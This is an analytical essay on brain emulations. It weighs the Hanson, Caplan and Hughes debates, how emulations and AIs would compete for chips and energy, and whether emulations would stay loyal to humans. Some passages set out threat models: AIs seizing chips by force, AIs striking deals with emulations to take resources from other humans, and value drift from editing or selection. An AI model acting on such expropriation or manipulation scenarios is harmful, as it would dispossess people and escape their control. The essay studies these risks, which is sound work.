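Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, estimated in a short assessment for Econlib (2016) that only about 2% of the book deals with biological humans. He thought a writer who was truly neutral about whether emulations have minds would have given humans about half. In a longer Econlib review, he also objected to Hanson's description of biological humans as "marginalized". He argued that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginal if they owned 90% of the modern world's property, and that, by the same reasoning, emulations would dominate humans no more than factory workers dominate shareholders.

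In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that very little happens to biological humans during the em era, so giving them equal space would have made the book very short. He had used words like "marginalized" because people at his talks disliked no longer being at the centre of events, even when they understood that humans might own most of the em world for a while. Caplan answered on Econlib that becoming rich and idle almost overnight is a very large event that would affect how many children people had, how they competed for status and what they believed.

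Caplan has the stronger argument on the question of who would side with whom. If biological humans own the hardware, they are the emulations' landlords and creditors, and how they use that position matters as much as anything the emulations do. Hanson says little about this, and he writes that the fate of biological humans is harder to predict because they are marginal to the em economy. His model is therefore weakest on the relationship between the two groups.

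Caplan calculates that emulations, which would live through many generations in one human year, might soon seize the owners' property. He thinks employers would prevent this by copying only the most docile people and treating the copies as slaves. Hanson's *My Questions For Bryan* answers that a docile workforce wouldn't change his main results, because fast copying would lower wages and speed up growth whatever the workers' temperament.

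### Could an economy double every month?

Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argued that zoning rules, scarce materials and a shortage of good sites would slow growth, and that if emulations were bad at even one essential task, everything else would have to wait for biological humans to do it. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's present growth rate.

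Hanson replied that a forager could have said the same about farming, and a farmer about industry. Growth rates have twice jumped more than fiftyfold despite real obstacles. They delay the start of an era, he argued, but a city or nation that removed them could quickly come to dominate the world, so somebody eventually would. Caplan still disagreed, arguing that an economy that doubles every month has to get past an accelerating series of bottlenecks. He put the chance of such growth at one in a million at most, even if emulations exist.

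The historical pattern is weak evidence because it includes only two jumps, and neither happened within a year or two. Caplan's odds seem too confident in the other direction, since he doesn't dispute that ordinary growth models predict much faster growth once factories can make workers. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* considers a possibility between the two, in which growth accelerates for a time and then slows because of limits such as land or energy.

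The dispute matters to biological humans because Hanson's comforting conclusion depends on fast growth, while his alarming one, that wages fall to the price of hardware, holds even if the economy grows slowly. If emulations only doubled today's growth rate, the economy would take seven or eight years to double instead of fifteen. A worker with a year's pay in savings would lose the whole wage at the start and wait most of a decade for those savings to double, so only people who already owned a lot would do well.

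### Could governments keep wages up?

In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, the bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia". The two then argued by email, and a journal Hughes edited published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). Hughes owned shares in investment funds, but he said most people had no confidence they would benefit from a boom that made their labour worthless. He wanted a basic income, limits on copying, and laws on pay and hours. He also suggested that emulations should spend at least 30% of their computing time on their own pursuits, and he wanted to slow the transition down.

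Hanson said he had never opposed such policies. Economists usually start with an unregulated case because it is the simplest, then ask what regulation would change. But he pressed Hughes on who "the poor" would be. A million copies living on subsistence wages might be a million poor people or one very rich clan. A biological human might have a hundred times a copy's income and still be unable to buy food. Hughes replied that he would take from the rich and give to the poor in any case, though he admitted the status of clans was a serious problem. He wondered whether a legislature might need two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

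Enforcement worried Hanson more. He gave an example in which an emulation costs $1 a year to run and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. John Smith, an emulation, wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost $1 million a year. If he secretly made 10,000 copies of himself, he would pay $10,000 a year plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to report him. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer in the world that could run an emulation. Hughes agreed that this would require global government, but he expected surveillance to become cheaper and thought voters should decide how much to accept.

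Hanson's example depends on hardware that is cheap and easy to hide. If each emulation needs 20,000 H100-equivalents, Smith's 10,000 copies would need 200 million, twice the number forecast for the world at the end of 2027. As long as emulations need anywhere near that much hardware, governments could count them. Hughes's limits on copying would be easiest to enforce in the early years, before hardware became cheap enough for the limits to matter much.

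Without the limits, a basic income for emulations would leave them no better off. If every copy receives a payment b, a copy is worth making whenever w + b > h + m. In the invented market for contract lawyers, a payment of $10,000 would let the second clan keep making copies until the wage fell from $21,000 to $11,000. There would then be about 909,000 lawyers instead of 476,000, each still receiving $21,000 in total.

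### Who gains from another copy?

Hanson suggested in 1994 that governments tax emulations and give the money to people who lost out, and he noted that, counting each copy as a person, this would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich. Under his own wage model, however, the tax would not make each copy poorer, because it would act like a rise in the price of hardware. With a tax of $19,000 per copy, the second clan would stop copying at a wage of $40,000, when there were 250,000 lawyers, and each copy would still keep its $1,000. Biological lawyers could just about stay in business. Clients would get less legal work for their money, and hardware suppliers would sell little more than half as much. The clan would also be smaller, which its members might mind.

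Owners of chips, power stations and the land under em cities would therefore oppose such a tax, because they profit from every additional emulation willing to work for less. Any emulations rich enough to own these assets would oppose it too. People who live on wages lose from each additional emulation. A biological lawyer and an emulated one are rivals, because each would earn more if the other left the market. The emulated lawyer competes just as much with emulations from other clans, and she might support a limit on copying that exempted her own clan. A biological human with a large portfolio would gain more from cheap emulations than from helping biological workers keep their jobs.

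## Would emulations and AIs compete for the same chips and power?

Biological workers and AIs mostly use different resources. An emulation would run on the same chips as an AI, so whenever it ran, the owner could have used that hardware to run AIs instead. Sharing hardware would more likely show how expensive emulations are, though Hanson thinks it would help them win back work.

### Hanson's case for a comeback

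Hanson raised his estimate for *The Age of Em* to 80% based on an argument about why some old technologies vanish and others survive. He thinks the outcome depends on how large the new technology's average advantage is compared with how much that advantage varies between uses. Asphalt carries nearly all traffic that once ran on gravel, but people still walk despite having cars and trains, and builders still use wood despite having steel.

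He gives no formula, but a simple one captures the idea. Suppose the new technology's advantage follows a normal distribution across tasks, with average d and standard deviation s. The old technology keeps the tasks where the advantage is negative, which is a share

Φ(−d/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d equals s, the old technology keeps 16% of tasks. If d is three times s, it keeps about 0.1%.

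Mental work and software are both extremely varied. That makes s large, so brains might keep many jobs long after computers do most jobs. Brains are threatened mainly by their hardware, because chips improve quickly while neurons barely change. This holds in every job, so d keeps growing while s stays constant. Emulation would end that disadvantage, because a brain's "software" would also run on chips and benefit from each new generation. Only differences in software quality would remain. Hanson expects emulations, which would be much cheaper than biological workers, to take back many of the tasks people had lost to computers and to keep some of them for a long time.

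Hanson also thinks brain software is unusually good. Programmers build systems out of separate modules, which is quick but makes the systems decay sooner as people keep changing them. Brains combine their skills much more tightly, and he doubts anyone could match them at their best tasks without an unrealistically large investment. He told Gizmodo that employers still pay far more to rent human workers than to rent machines, which he took as a sign that people still create far more value.

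Hanson's *Can Human-Like Software Win?* considers why people expect brain-like software to lose even on equal hardware. They say other software could avoid human biases, remember more reliably and be easier to understand and modify. But in Hanson's 2017 poll of his Twitter followers, only a quarter expected brain-like software to lose badly to familiar kinds. The respondents' pessimism came mostly from a belief that entirely new kinds of software would appear. Hanson found this odd, because a new kind would start with less investment behind it, while brain software already fits human language, firms and law.

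His followers have turned out to be right. Today's AIs are very different from hand-written software. Because they learned from human writing, they have picked up much of the fit with language and institutions that Hanson saw as an advantage of the brain.

Hanson's argument also depends on AI progress being gradual. He calls it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to find a few insights and quickly build a system that beats everything else at nearly all mental work, because no recent innovation has brought so large an advance at once. If no team does that, he reasons, plenty of jobs will be left whenever emulations arrive. So far he has been right that no team would leap ahead, since several companies have reached similar abilities within months of each other. But AI from many teams can take over jobs as thoroughly as AI from one team, provided it does so before emulations arrive. The teams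 will probably have decades, unless AI speeds up the work on emulation.

### Why AIs get more work from a chip

Emulations would be at a disadvantage on shared hardware, because engineers designed it for AI. An H100 owes most of its speed to tensor cores, circuits that multiply large blocks of numbers at once, which is nearly all of the work in running today's AIs. A brain model can't use them, because each time a neuron fires, its signal goes to roughly 2,000 synapses scattered across the computer's memory. By the 2026 memo's figures, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second for an AI but only 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for a brain model.

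An emulation also needs most of its chips for their memory, so it leaves most of their computing speed unused. Its 20,000 chips could perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second if they ran AIs, but the emulation would use about 6 × 10¹⁷, or 3%.

The brain's design adds further waste. Evolution was limited to slow chemical signals, and much of the brain does jobs unrelated to abstract thought, such as keeping the body upright. AI developers can leave those parts out. Engineers compressing an emulation could leave out some of them too, but a faithful copy of how a person thinks would keep the inefficiencies in that thinking.

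A chip company could design hardware for emulations, with a lot of memory and modest processors. Emulations and AIs would then use somewhat different chips, though they would still compete for factory capacity and electricity. A few dozen emulations would be too few customers to pay for the design.

### What an emulation has to earn

Chip owners can rent their chips to the highest bidder. A working emulation can therefore cover the cost of its chips only if it earns at least as much per chip-hour (one hour's use of one chip) as the best rival use of them.

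*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) shows why cheaper chips wouldn't help. It models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work, given enough computation. An hour of a person's work is then worth at most the computation it saves. Let p be the price of a chip-hour and a the number of chip-hours an AI needs to do what the worker does in an hour. Nobody will pay the worker more than pa for that hour, and for a given a, this limit falls as chips get cheaper.

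Restrepo has biological workers in mind, but it is easy to add an emulation. If it uses e chip-hours for each hour of work, it costs pe to run, and it breaks even only when

pa ≥ pe, or simply a ≥ e.

The price of chips doesn't affect whether an emulation can compete with an AI. Halving it halves the emulation's costs, but also halves what the emulation can charge, because the AI's costs fall too. The emulation survives only if it does the job with no more computation than the AI needs.

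A biological worker uses no chips, so this test doesn't apply to them. In Restrepo's model, human wages stay above zero and on average exceed what people earned before AI, even though labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. The model leaves out land and food, so those wages might still not cover the cost of living. But the model suggests that an emulation working for wages would be more exposed to competition from AIs than a biological worker would.

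At present, an emulation would need far more chips than an instance of a leading AI model. An instance is one running copy, which uses 8 to 16 chips. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, which costs $40,000 an hour at the memo's price of $2 per chip-hour, could run either one emulation or between 1,250 and 2,500 AI instances. The emulation would do between one and five hours of human work per hour, depending on its speed.

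| Use of the chips | Chips | Cost per hour | What it has to earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full emulation at human speed | 20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 per hour of its work |
| Full emulation at five times human speed | 20,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 per hour of its work |
| One AI instance | 8–16 | $16–$32 | $16–$32 per hour |
| One instance of a much larger AI | 100 | $200 | $200 per hour |
| Compressed emulation at human speed | 8 | $16 | $16 per hour of its work |

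Even at its fastest, the full emulation would have to produce at least 250 times as much value per hour of work as an AI instance. If future AIs needed 100 chips each, the multiple would fall to 40, but developers would build such large models only if they were worth the extra cost.

The last row assumes that engineers can compress an emulation until it needs only about 10¹⁵ operations per second. It would then cost about the same to run as an AI instance but get much less done. Writing a 2,000-word report takes an AI about 3,000 tokens, or word fragments, which cost between three and nine cents at the memo's prices. The same report would cost $64 if the compressed emulation took four hours to write it. Even if the AI first wrote 100 times as much private reasoning, its report would cost only $3 to $9.

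Compression would also have to shrink the person's memories, because eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, about one three-thousandth of what the full emulation needs. Shrinking them makes it even less certain that the copy would still be the same person.

The remaining market is work where the client wants a particular person. A company might want its late founder's judgement, or a family might want to keep talking to a grandmother. AIs could imitate either, but some clients would pay extra for an emulation. At 40 hours a week and human speed, a compressed emulation would cost about $33,000 a year, which many companies and some families could afford. A full emulation would cost about $83 million. If compression works, Hanson's comeback might therefore happen on a small scale in jobs that depend on identity.

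### Wages, capital and patrons

AIs would limit what a wage-earning emulation could charge for its work, and their demand for chips would raise its cost of living. The memo's figure of $2 an hour for an H100 is already too low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 as the mid-October level of an index of rental transactions, and $3.53 as the median advertised price. The extra 74 cents an hour would add about $130 million a year to the cost of running a full emulation nonstop.

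An emulation that owned chips might welcome the same price rise. If it occupies n chips and owns k of them, a rise of Δp in the hourly rent changes its net income by

(k − n) × Δp.

An emulation that owned 30,000 chips and ran on 20,000 of them could rent the other 10,000 to AIs. If the hourly rent per chip rose by 74 cents, it would earn another $7,400 an hour. Restrepo expects nearly all income to go to the owners of computing capacity eventually, so this emulation would get richer as AIs became more productive. It would have to keep reinvesting, since chips wear out or become obsolete within several years.

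The wage earner would therefore have good reason to support limits on AIs. The owner would want AIs to flourish, but only as long as they kept paying rent. It would fear expropriation, with AIs taking its chips by force or by getting the law changed. Biological shareholders would have the same fear, so emulated and biological owners might defend property rights together.

Wage-earning emulations and biological workers would find it harder to agree on a policy. A tax on AIs' use of chips would help both by making AI work more expensive. A tax on every chip-hour would still help biological workers, but it would ruin an emulation that needed more chips than its AI competitor.

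Most early emulations would probably have neither wages nor capital, so they would depend on a patron, such as a government, a family or an AI. The patron could switch them off and run AIs instead, and would be more tempted to do so the more AIs could earn on the same chips. Emulations would therefore have reason to please their patrons.

### When land and energy run short

Chips are only scarce for as long as factories can't make more of them. Land is permanently scarce, and energy may be scarce for a long time. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, models an economy in which humans and machines both supply work and both use up part of the output to maintain themselves and multiply. Output is

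Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T),

where L_h and L_m are human and machine labour, A_h and A_m are their productivity, and T is a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. Everything the economy produces goes to one group or the other. When machines aren't very productive, the two groups compete for resources. When machines are more productive, they add enough to output for humans to gain from having them around.

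Humans could still end up with very little. How much each group gets depends on what it owns at the start, how patiently it saves, and whether anyone uses trickery or force. Korinek shows that an economy could function without any humans.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, describe how competition between people and AIs might unfold. At first, AIs mostly need things that people have little use for, such as silicon, and people gain from trading with them. As AIs multiply, they bid up the price of land and energy. Eventually many people can't afford to raise enough children to replace themselves, and the human population shrinks without anyone starving.

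Korinek and Stiglitz compare how efficiently humans and AIs produce things and how cheaply they can make more of themselves. AIs improve quickly in both respects, while human biology hardly changes. An emulation would get cheaper to run as chips improved, but it would work about as well as the person it came from unless engineers altered its mind.

If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, as Korinek and Stiglitz suppose, the cost of an emulation would fall from $8,000 per subjective hour to a senior professional's rate of $200 in about 11 years. AIs would get cheaper just as fast, so emulations might start to undercut biological workers without ever catching up with AIs, and would then compete with both.

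On today's hardware, uploading would raise a person's energy use, although Korinek and Stiglitz also mention it as a way for hard-pressed people to live on less energy. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, while 20,000 H100s can draw 14 megawatts. A compressed emulation on eight chips would need up to about six kilowatts, which is not far from what a person in a rich country uses in total, counting heating, transport and industry.

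One proposed remedy is a human "reservation". People already own much of the world's land and energy, and a law could forbid them to sell it to AIs. Without the ban, AIs could outbid people, because they may be more patient and earn more from the same resources. Such a law would have to classify emulations as human or machine. If they counted as human, they could own protected land and would want the law to last, but AIs might pay them to buy land for the AIs. If they counted as machines, a person could lose the right to own land by being scanned, and emulations would have good reason to join AIs in opposing the law.

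### Who wants more data centres?

Emulations and AIs would compete for existing chips, but most of them would gain from more chips, power and data centres. An emulation that lived by renting out chips might instead oppose new data centres, as some landlords oppose new housing, because the new supply would lower its income.

Biological humans can also gain from more computing, but they need farmland, drinking water and a climate in which crops grow. Emulations themselves would need none of these, apart from water for cooling. Their data centres could stand in deserts or on cold coasts where few people live, which would avoid some of the conflict. Data centre developers today often want to build near towns, and many residents object.

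On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. The side favouring limits won 40 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). Voters approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and refused to rezone four sites in Wilmington, Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

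Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, mentions concerns about electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also mentions water and air pollution. Mahoney quotes an organiser in northern Florida who heard about utility bills and data centres at almost every door.

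These votes don't measure national opinion. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so many of these places already had organised opponents, and nine of the 40 results were non-binding. Even so, by Mahoney's account, 77% of those who voted opposed data-centre development. Six earlier local votes in 2026 had gone the same way.

An emulation's data centre would raise the same complaints, even though none of these measures was about whether digital minds should exist. Bonatesta reports that voters in Grove City, Ohio, must now approve any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts or uses over 500,000 gallons of water a day. Running 20,000 H100s at full power would take 14 megawatts for the chips alone, and cooling and other equipment could bring the total above 20. A company might therefore need voter approval to house a single emulation there.

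Such opposition could change whether emulations and AIs are allies or rivals. While total computing is uncapped, both have an interest in persuading towns to allow new data centres. If voters or governments capped it, each new full emulation would displace more than a thousand AI instances, and the two groups would become rivals. Biological humans could widen the split by making exceptions. For example, a town might refuse a data centre for AIs but accept one that ran emulations of its own former residents, if its inspectors could tell them apart.

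## Would emulations keep human values and loyalties?

A town that made an exception for its former residents would be trusting them to stay loyal after they became software. The reason to trust them is that an emulation starts with a human's motives and remembers that person's family and country. If those attachments last, it would probably side with biological humans in a conflict with AIs.

Each step of this argument is open to doubt. Even if every step holds, emulations might not be loyal to humanity as a whole, because someone can love their family and country and care very little about the other eight billion people.

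### Motives, memories and attachments

A faithful emulation would, almost by definition, keep the original person's motives. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of somebody keen on emulation would stay keen, since otherwise it wouldn't be faithful. The same reasoning applies to a parent's love for a daughter. It is less certain whether engineers could make such a faithful copy, and whether they would be copying a particular person at all.

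*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary emulation called Emma, whose makers combine brain scans from thousands of high-functioning volunteers. Many of her settings are averages across their brains, and at first her thinking is so incoherent that she hardly has beliefs or desires. Like the generic models that may come before copies of individuals, she would have no relatives. If she later became coherent, her first attachments might well be to the staff who trained her.

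An emulation of one person would have to remember that person's family to count as a success, but it might not care about them. It might recall every one of its daughter's birthdays and feel little for her. It would also inherit the person's worse motives. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which considers how brain research might make AI safer, calls human motives a "double-edged sword" because they may include aggression and a desire for power.

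Whether attachments last depends partly on other people. Friendships fade without contact, and an emulation could keep in touch with its family only if they wanted to and whoever ran its hardware allowed it. Hanson thought an emulation with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Even with a good connection, some families would treat the emulation as an impostor. It might then feel closer to other emulations, or to the AIs it worked with, than to relatives who refused to speak to it.

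### Does wanting human things make someone humane?

Roger Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* that having human desires is different from caring about other people's desires, an objection that would apply even to a perfect copy. That kind of caring is rare enough to have a special name, love, and societies that rely on conscience still need locks and police. Dearnaley thinks a truly well-aligned agent would have no selfish wishes and would want to survive only so that it could keep helping, a standard that even devoted parents don't meet.

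Dearnaley also argues that human decency works among people of roughly equal power. Laws can control criminals because few criminals are much more capable than the police. If people's IQs differed by more than a factor of two or three, he expects the cleverest would exploit the rest. Even a very moral person with superhuman abilities might start managing everyone's life for their own good. He also doubts that a powerful emulation would settle for a virtual palace, because dictators want obedience and admiration. They rarely retire, because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely. Dearnaley therefore considers emulation more dangerous than AI and wants a smarter, well-aligned AI to police any enhanced emulations.

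This argument is persuasive about enhanced emulations, but the first ones would probably be much weaker. They would think at most about five times as fast as a biological human, occupy thousands of chips each, and live among AIs smarter than them. Power would be fairly evenly balanced between such an emulation and a biological human, and human decency works best under those conditions. The danger would grow as hardware became cheaper or engineers made emulations more intelligent.

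Dearnaley also sets a very high standard. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that emulations need only be safer than other routes to advanced AI to be an improvement. Dearnaley accepts that most people have a conscience and so are less badly misaligned than an AI that wants only paperclips. Ordinary human values rule out a vast range of outcomes that an alien mind might accept. Hardly anyone, however selfish, would want to strip the Earth of its air to keep machines from corroding, and even a tyrant who craves admiration needs other people to admire him.

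Emulations with human values could still be dangerous, since history's worst rulers had human values too. Those values include spite, which an indifferent AI would lack, so a powerful and cruel emulation might do things worse than killing everyone. Human descent is a good reason to expect emulations to help biological humans resist extermination, but most disputes wouldn't be about survival, and it is a much weaker reason to expect help in a dispute over chips or taxes. An emulation that would fight to stop AIs from exterminating biological humans might still join AIs in lobbying for cheaper electricity.

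### Errors and edits

Even a good copy could change once it started running. One likely cause is a mistake in the rules for how synapses strengthen and weaken. People who lose a large part of the brain to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, but small chemical changes can alter mood, memory and personality. Common antidepressants affect how people process emotions, and sedatives such as benzodiazepines interfere with forming memories. A difference of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think.

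An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble someone who had taken a strong drug for years. Friends would recognise the person but notice different moods and reactions to events. Larger errors might leave the emulation insane, or act like permanent drunkenness. Such errors wouldn't specifically shift its loyalty towards AIs, but they would probably weaken old attachments more often than strengthen them.

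The family might not notice at first. If they questioned the emulation on its first day, it would answer from memories in the scan, and the errors would build up over the following months. The emulation might not notice either, because it would be judging its feelings with the same faulty brain. Restoring it from a backup would bring back the old loyalties but erase everything it had learned since the backup was made.

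Somebody could also change an emulation on purpose. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* mentions the danger that a person's mind could be run on a system controlled by someone who doesn't have that person's interests at heart. That could be an employer, a government or an AI. Dearnaley suggests that society might let emulations use digital advantages such as speed only if they accepted changes that made them better aligned. A reader commenting on *3. Uploading* argues that if people couldn't align AI, they could edit and monitor an emulation instead, because they would have complete access to a brain that neuroscience already partly understands. The reader admits that this would mean enslaving and experimenting on a human-like mind, but would accept it if humanity's survival were at stake.

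Dearnaley thinks that making a person reliably selfless would be technically harder than making an AI so, and that persuading every emulation to agree would be extremely difficult politically. If only AIs are skilled enough to do the editing, biological humans would also have to trust them to install loyalty to biological humans. But if they could trust AIs that far, they would have less need of loyal emulations.

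Legal and moral limits on editing might be weak. In Emma's story, she eventually passes intelligence thresholds that trigger safety requirements. If those resembled the rules for AIs, her makers might have to retrain her until she met them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* also criticises a 2024 simulation of the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease, whose creators remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike experiments on patients, have no limits. That simulation was nothing like a person, but the same attitude towards a full emulation would leave it with little protection.

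Successful editing would make an emulation loyal to whatever the editor chose, so its human childhood would no longer be the reason to trust it.

### Selection for productive minds

Hanson argued in 1994 that a population's values can change even if nobody edits anyone's mind. Biological evolution now changes human values more slowly than the economy changes, because people take decades to raise a few children who only partly share their outlook. An emulation could quickly have thousands of copies that start with almost exactly its values, so any values that led to more copies would spread quickly.

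Hanson expected the winners to be capable people who would work for very little and who value life even when it is hard. Investors would speed up this selection by lending to people with "extreme and pliable values", who would be the most likely to repay. They could also try crude methods, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, on copies that started from the same state, and keep whatever worked. Hanson didn't recommend these methods and suspected they would be unnecessary, because people already vary so much. He also thought members of a very large clan would try hard to differ from each other, as identical twins who grow up together do.

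Over many rounds of copying, the surviving emulations would mostly want to earn money to buy more copies. Those too shy about copying would fall behind, while those that copied recklessly would multiply at first but eventually fall behind in both numbers and wealth. Spending that didn't raise long-term productivity would disappear. Many emulations would come to see deletion as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. Hanson thought the desire for children would be the hardest to change, even though raising a child would be a poor investment. Helping biological relatives would usually be a poor investment too, and selection would work against it.

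How quickly this happened would depend on how fast the population grew. Suppose clans that support their biological relatives multiply by a factor a in each period, and clans that don't multiply by b. If the ratio of supportive to unsupportive emulations starts at r, then after t periods it is

r × (a/b)^t.

In an invented example, emulations that support their relatives initially outnumber the others nine to one. The others double in each period, while the supportive ones multiply by only 1.9 because they spend some of their money on relatives. The two groups are equal after about 43 periods. If the population doubles every month, as in Hanson's em economy, that takes three and a half years. If it doubles every 15 years, it takes more than six centuries.

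Selection through growth would therefore barely affect a few dozen expensive emulations, but their patrons would also select among them by choosing whom to keep running. An AI patron might prefer emulations with no strong feelings about biological humans. A biological patron would want emulations loyal to biological humans, and biological lenders might too, since they would have good reason to fund emulations that respected their property. Selection could therefore strengthen this loyalty as long as biological humans controlled the money.

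### Making an emulation cleverer

Engineers who wanted a more intelligent emulation, but didn't understand the brain well enough to design one, could use trial and error. They would make many copies, change each one at random, test them, keep the best and repeat. The test would measure only intelligence, so nothing would stop the emulation's values from changing. Drugs that slightly alter brain chemistry can change someone's personality, and making a person much cleverer would be a far bigger intervention.

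How far the values drifted would depend on whether they were related to test scores. If they were unrelated, the changes would partly cancel out, and the typical drift would grow with the square root of the number of rounds. After 100 rounds, it would be ten times the drift from one round. If less loyal copies tended to score slightly higher, perhaps because they spent less time worrying about their families, the changes would add up instead. The drift would then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so 100 rounds would produce 100 times the drift of one.

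A cautious team could stop after a small improvement, or leave long gaps between rounds so that the improved emulations could look for safer methods. The emulations might eventually understand their own minds well enough to become smarter without further value drift. But a team that waited would risk losing to one that didn't, so caution would require either a monopoly or strict regulation. The result might be a very powerful mind with partly human values, which might never want humanity extinct but still create a world that few people would choose.

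Most random changes to a brain do harm, so this process would also produce many mentally damaged copies. Anyone willing to do that to copies of themselves would be unusual, and might not worry much about losing their other values. Fortunately, there would be little reason to try it if AIs were already more intelligent than the modified emulations were likely to become.

### Whose brain would come first?

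The choice of the first few people to emulate could matter for a very long time. Hanson thought copies of the first few dozen might fill almost every job, because they would have more experience than later arrivals and employers would already know how well they worked. While emulations remain expensive, the first few dozen might be the whole emulation population.

Scanning would destroy the brain, so healthy volunteers would have to accept a high risk of dying without being successfully emulated. They would probably be less cautious than average, which is a worrying trait in anyone who might later gain power. But people who are enthusiastic about emulation also tend to be concerned about AI risk, which might make these volunteers more careful. Volunteers who were already dying would have less to lose and might be more typical.

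Hanson suggested that many early emulations might be cryonics patients, whose bodies or brains were frozen after death in the hope of later revival. Legal permission to dissect their brains might be easier to get. Using them would avoid asking living people to risk death, but it would weaken the case for loyalty. Someone who died in 2000 and woke as an emulation in 2060 might still feel attached to their family and country, but most of the family would be dead and the country would have changed a great deal.

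### What surveys say about who approves

Some researchers have worried that emulation would attract ruthless people who want superhuman abilities before anyone else has them. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, looked for evidence of this among 1,007 native English speakers recruited online. Participants answered questions about their personality and what disgusts them, and judged 12 moral dilemmas. They then read a story in which a scientist injects himself with tiny robots that replace his neurons one by one and copy them to a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up inside the machine. Participants then answered nine questions about how much they approved of what he did.

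| Trait | Correlation with approval | Share of variation in approval |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual disgust | −0.32 | 10% |
| Willingness to harm one person to save several | 0.26 | 7% |
| Machiavellianism | 0.18 | 3% |
| Psychopathy | 0.15 | 2% |
| Narcissism | −0.01 | 0% |

The team had predicted that people higher in psychopathy would be more approving, but that link disappeared after small changes to the statistical model. They then tried Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people for long-term gain, which fitted the data better. This second analysis was exploratory, so another team should repeat it with new participants before anyone relies on it.

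Even if the result is right, the effect is small. Suppose approval and Machiavellianism are both normally distributed, and only the 10% of people who approve most would volunteer. A correlation of 0.18 would then put the average volunteer about a third of a standard deviation above the population mean in Machiavellianism, higher than about 62% of people. Whoever chose the first dozen people could easily outweigh this effect, in either direction, by selecting them for character.

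Four earlier studies, reported in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018), give a different impression. They tested 952 people: 268 Americans online, 160 and 221 visitors to a Finnish library, and 303 members of Finnish student associations. Interest in science fiction predicted approval in all four. In the Finnish studies, approval was 0.2 to 0.3 points higher for each extra point of interest on a seven-point scale. It was 0.1 to 0.3 points lower for each extra point of concern about moral purity. Sexual disgust, measured in only two studies, was also associated with lower approval, by about 0.2 points.

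The group of 160 also took a personality test that measured honesty and humility, a trait close to the opposite of Machiavellianism. The trait had no significant link with approval, but a sample of 160 would miss a correlation as small as 0.18 more than a third of the time, so this is only weak evidence against the later result. The link with science fiction is better supported, because Brewer and Cuddy also found it in a separate survey of 1,015 Americans (*Science fiction, science news, and attitudes toward speculative technologies*).

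These findings reveal little about how emulations would behave. People can approve of a scientist in a story without wanting to do what he did, and most of those who wanted to wouldn't be chosen for emulation. Similarly, *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* found that 79.5% of 249 respondents thought professional cryopreservation should be up to the individual, which doesn't mean that they wanted it for themselves. The people in these studies also answered as biological humans with ordinary lives, and no survey can show how they would act after years as software.

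The studies are more useful as a guide to how biological humans might receive emulations, since participants were judging somebody else's decision. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, analysed further answers from the same 1,007 people as in 2021. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, average approval was 4.58 among those who didn't believe in an afterlife, 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among believers, so many participants must have disapproved. In the study of 160 library visitors, it made no significant difference whether the scientist moved into a computer, an artificial brain, a human-like robot or a chimpanzee. With about 40 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it found no evidence that a human-looking body would make a disapproving family more accepting.

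### Loyal to whom?

Even an emulation that kept all its attachments would mostly be attached to particular people. AIs could exploit this by offering to protect those people. Suppose there are 50 emulations and each cares deeply about 100 biological humans. That makes at most 5,000 people, fewer than one in a million of those alive. AIs that wanted to take resources from everyone else could spare them all while giving up almost nothing, and each emulation would have got what it wanted most.

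Such a deal might fail because the 5,000 care about other people. The lawyer's daughter has friends and perhaps a husband and in-laws, and she might never forgive her mother for accepting. Loyalty to a few people can therefore extend to many others, provided the emulation listens to the people it loves. But either side could also threaten the daughter to force the lawyer to change sides.

Family loyalty can also set an emulation against other biological humans. Dearnaley observes that dictators want palaces for their relatives, and expects powerful emulations to want physical palaces for relatives who are still biological. Loyalty to a country can outlast everyone the emulation knew, but it has a similar effect. Two emulations loyal to rival countries might fight each other, each with biological humans and AIs on its side.

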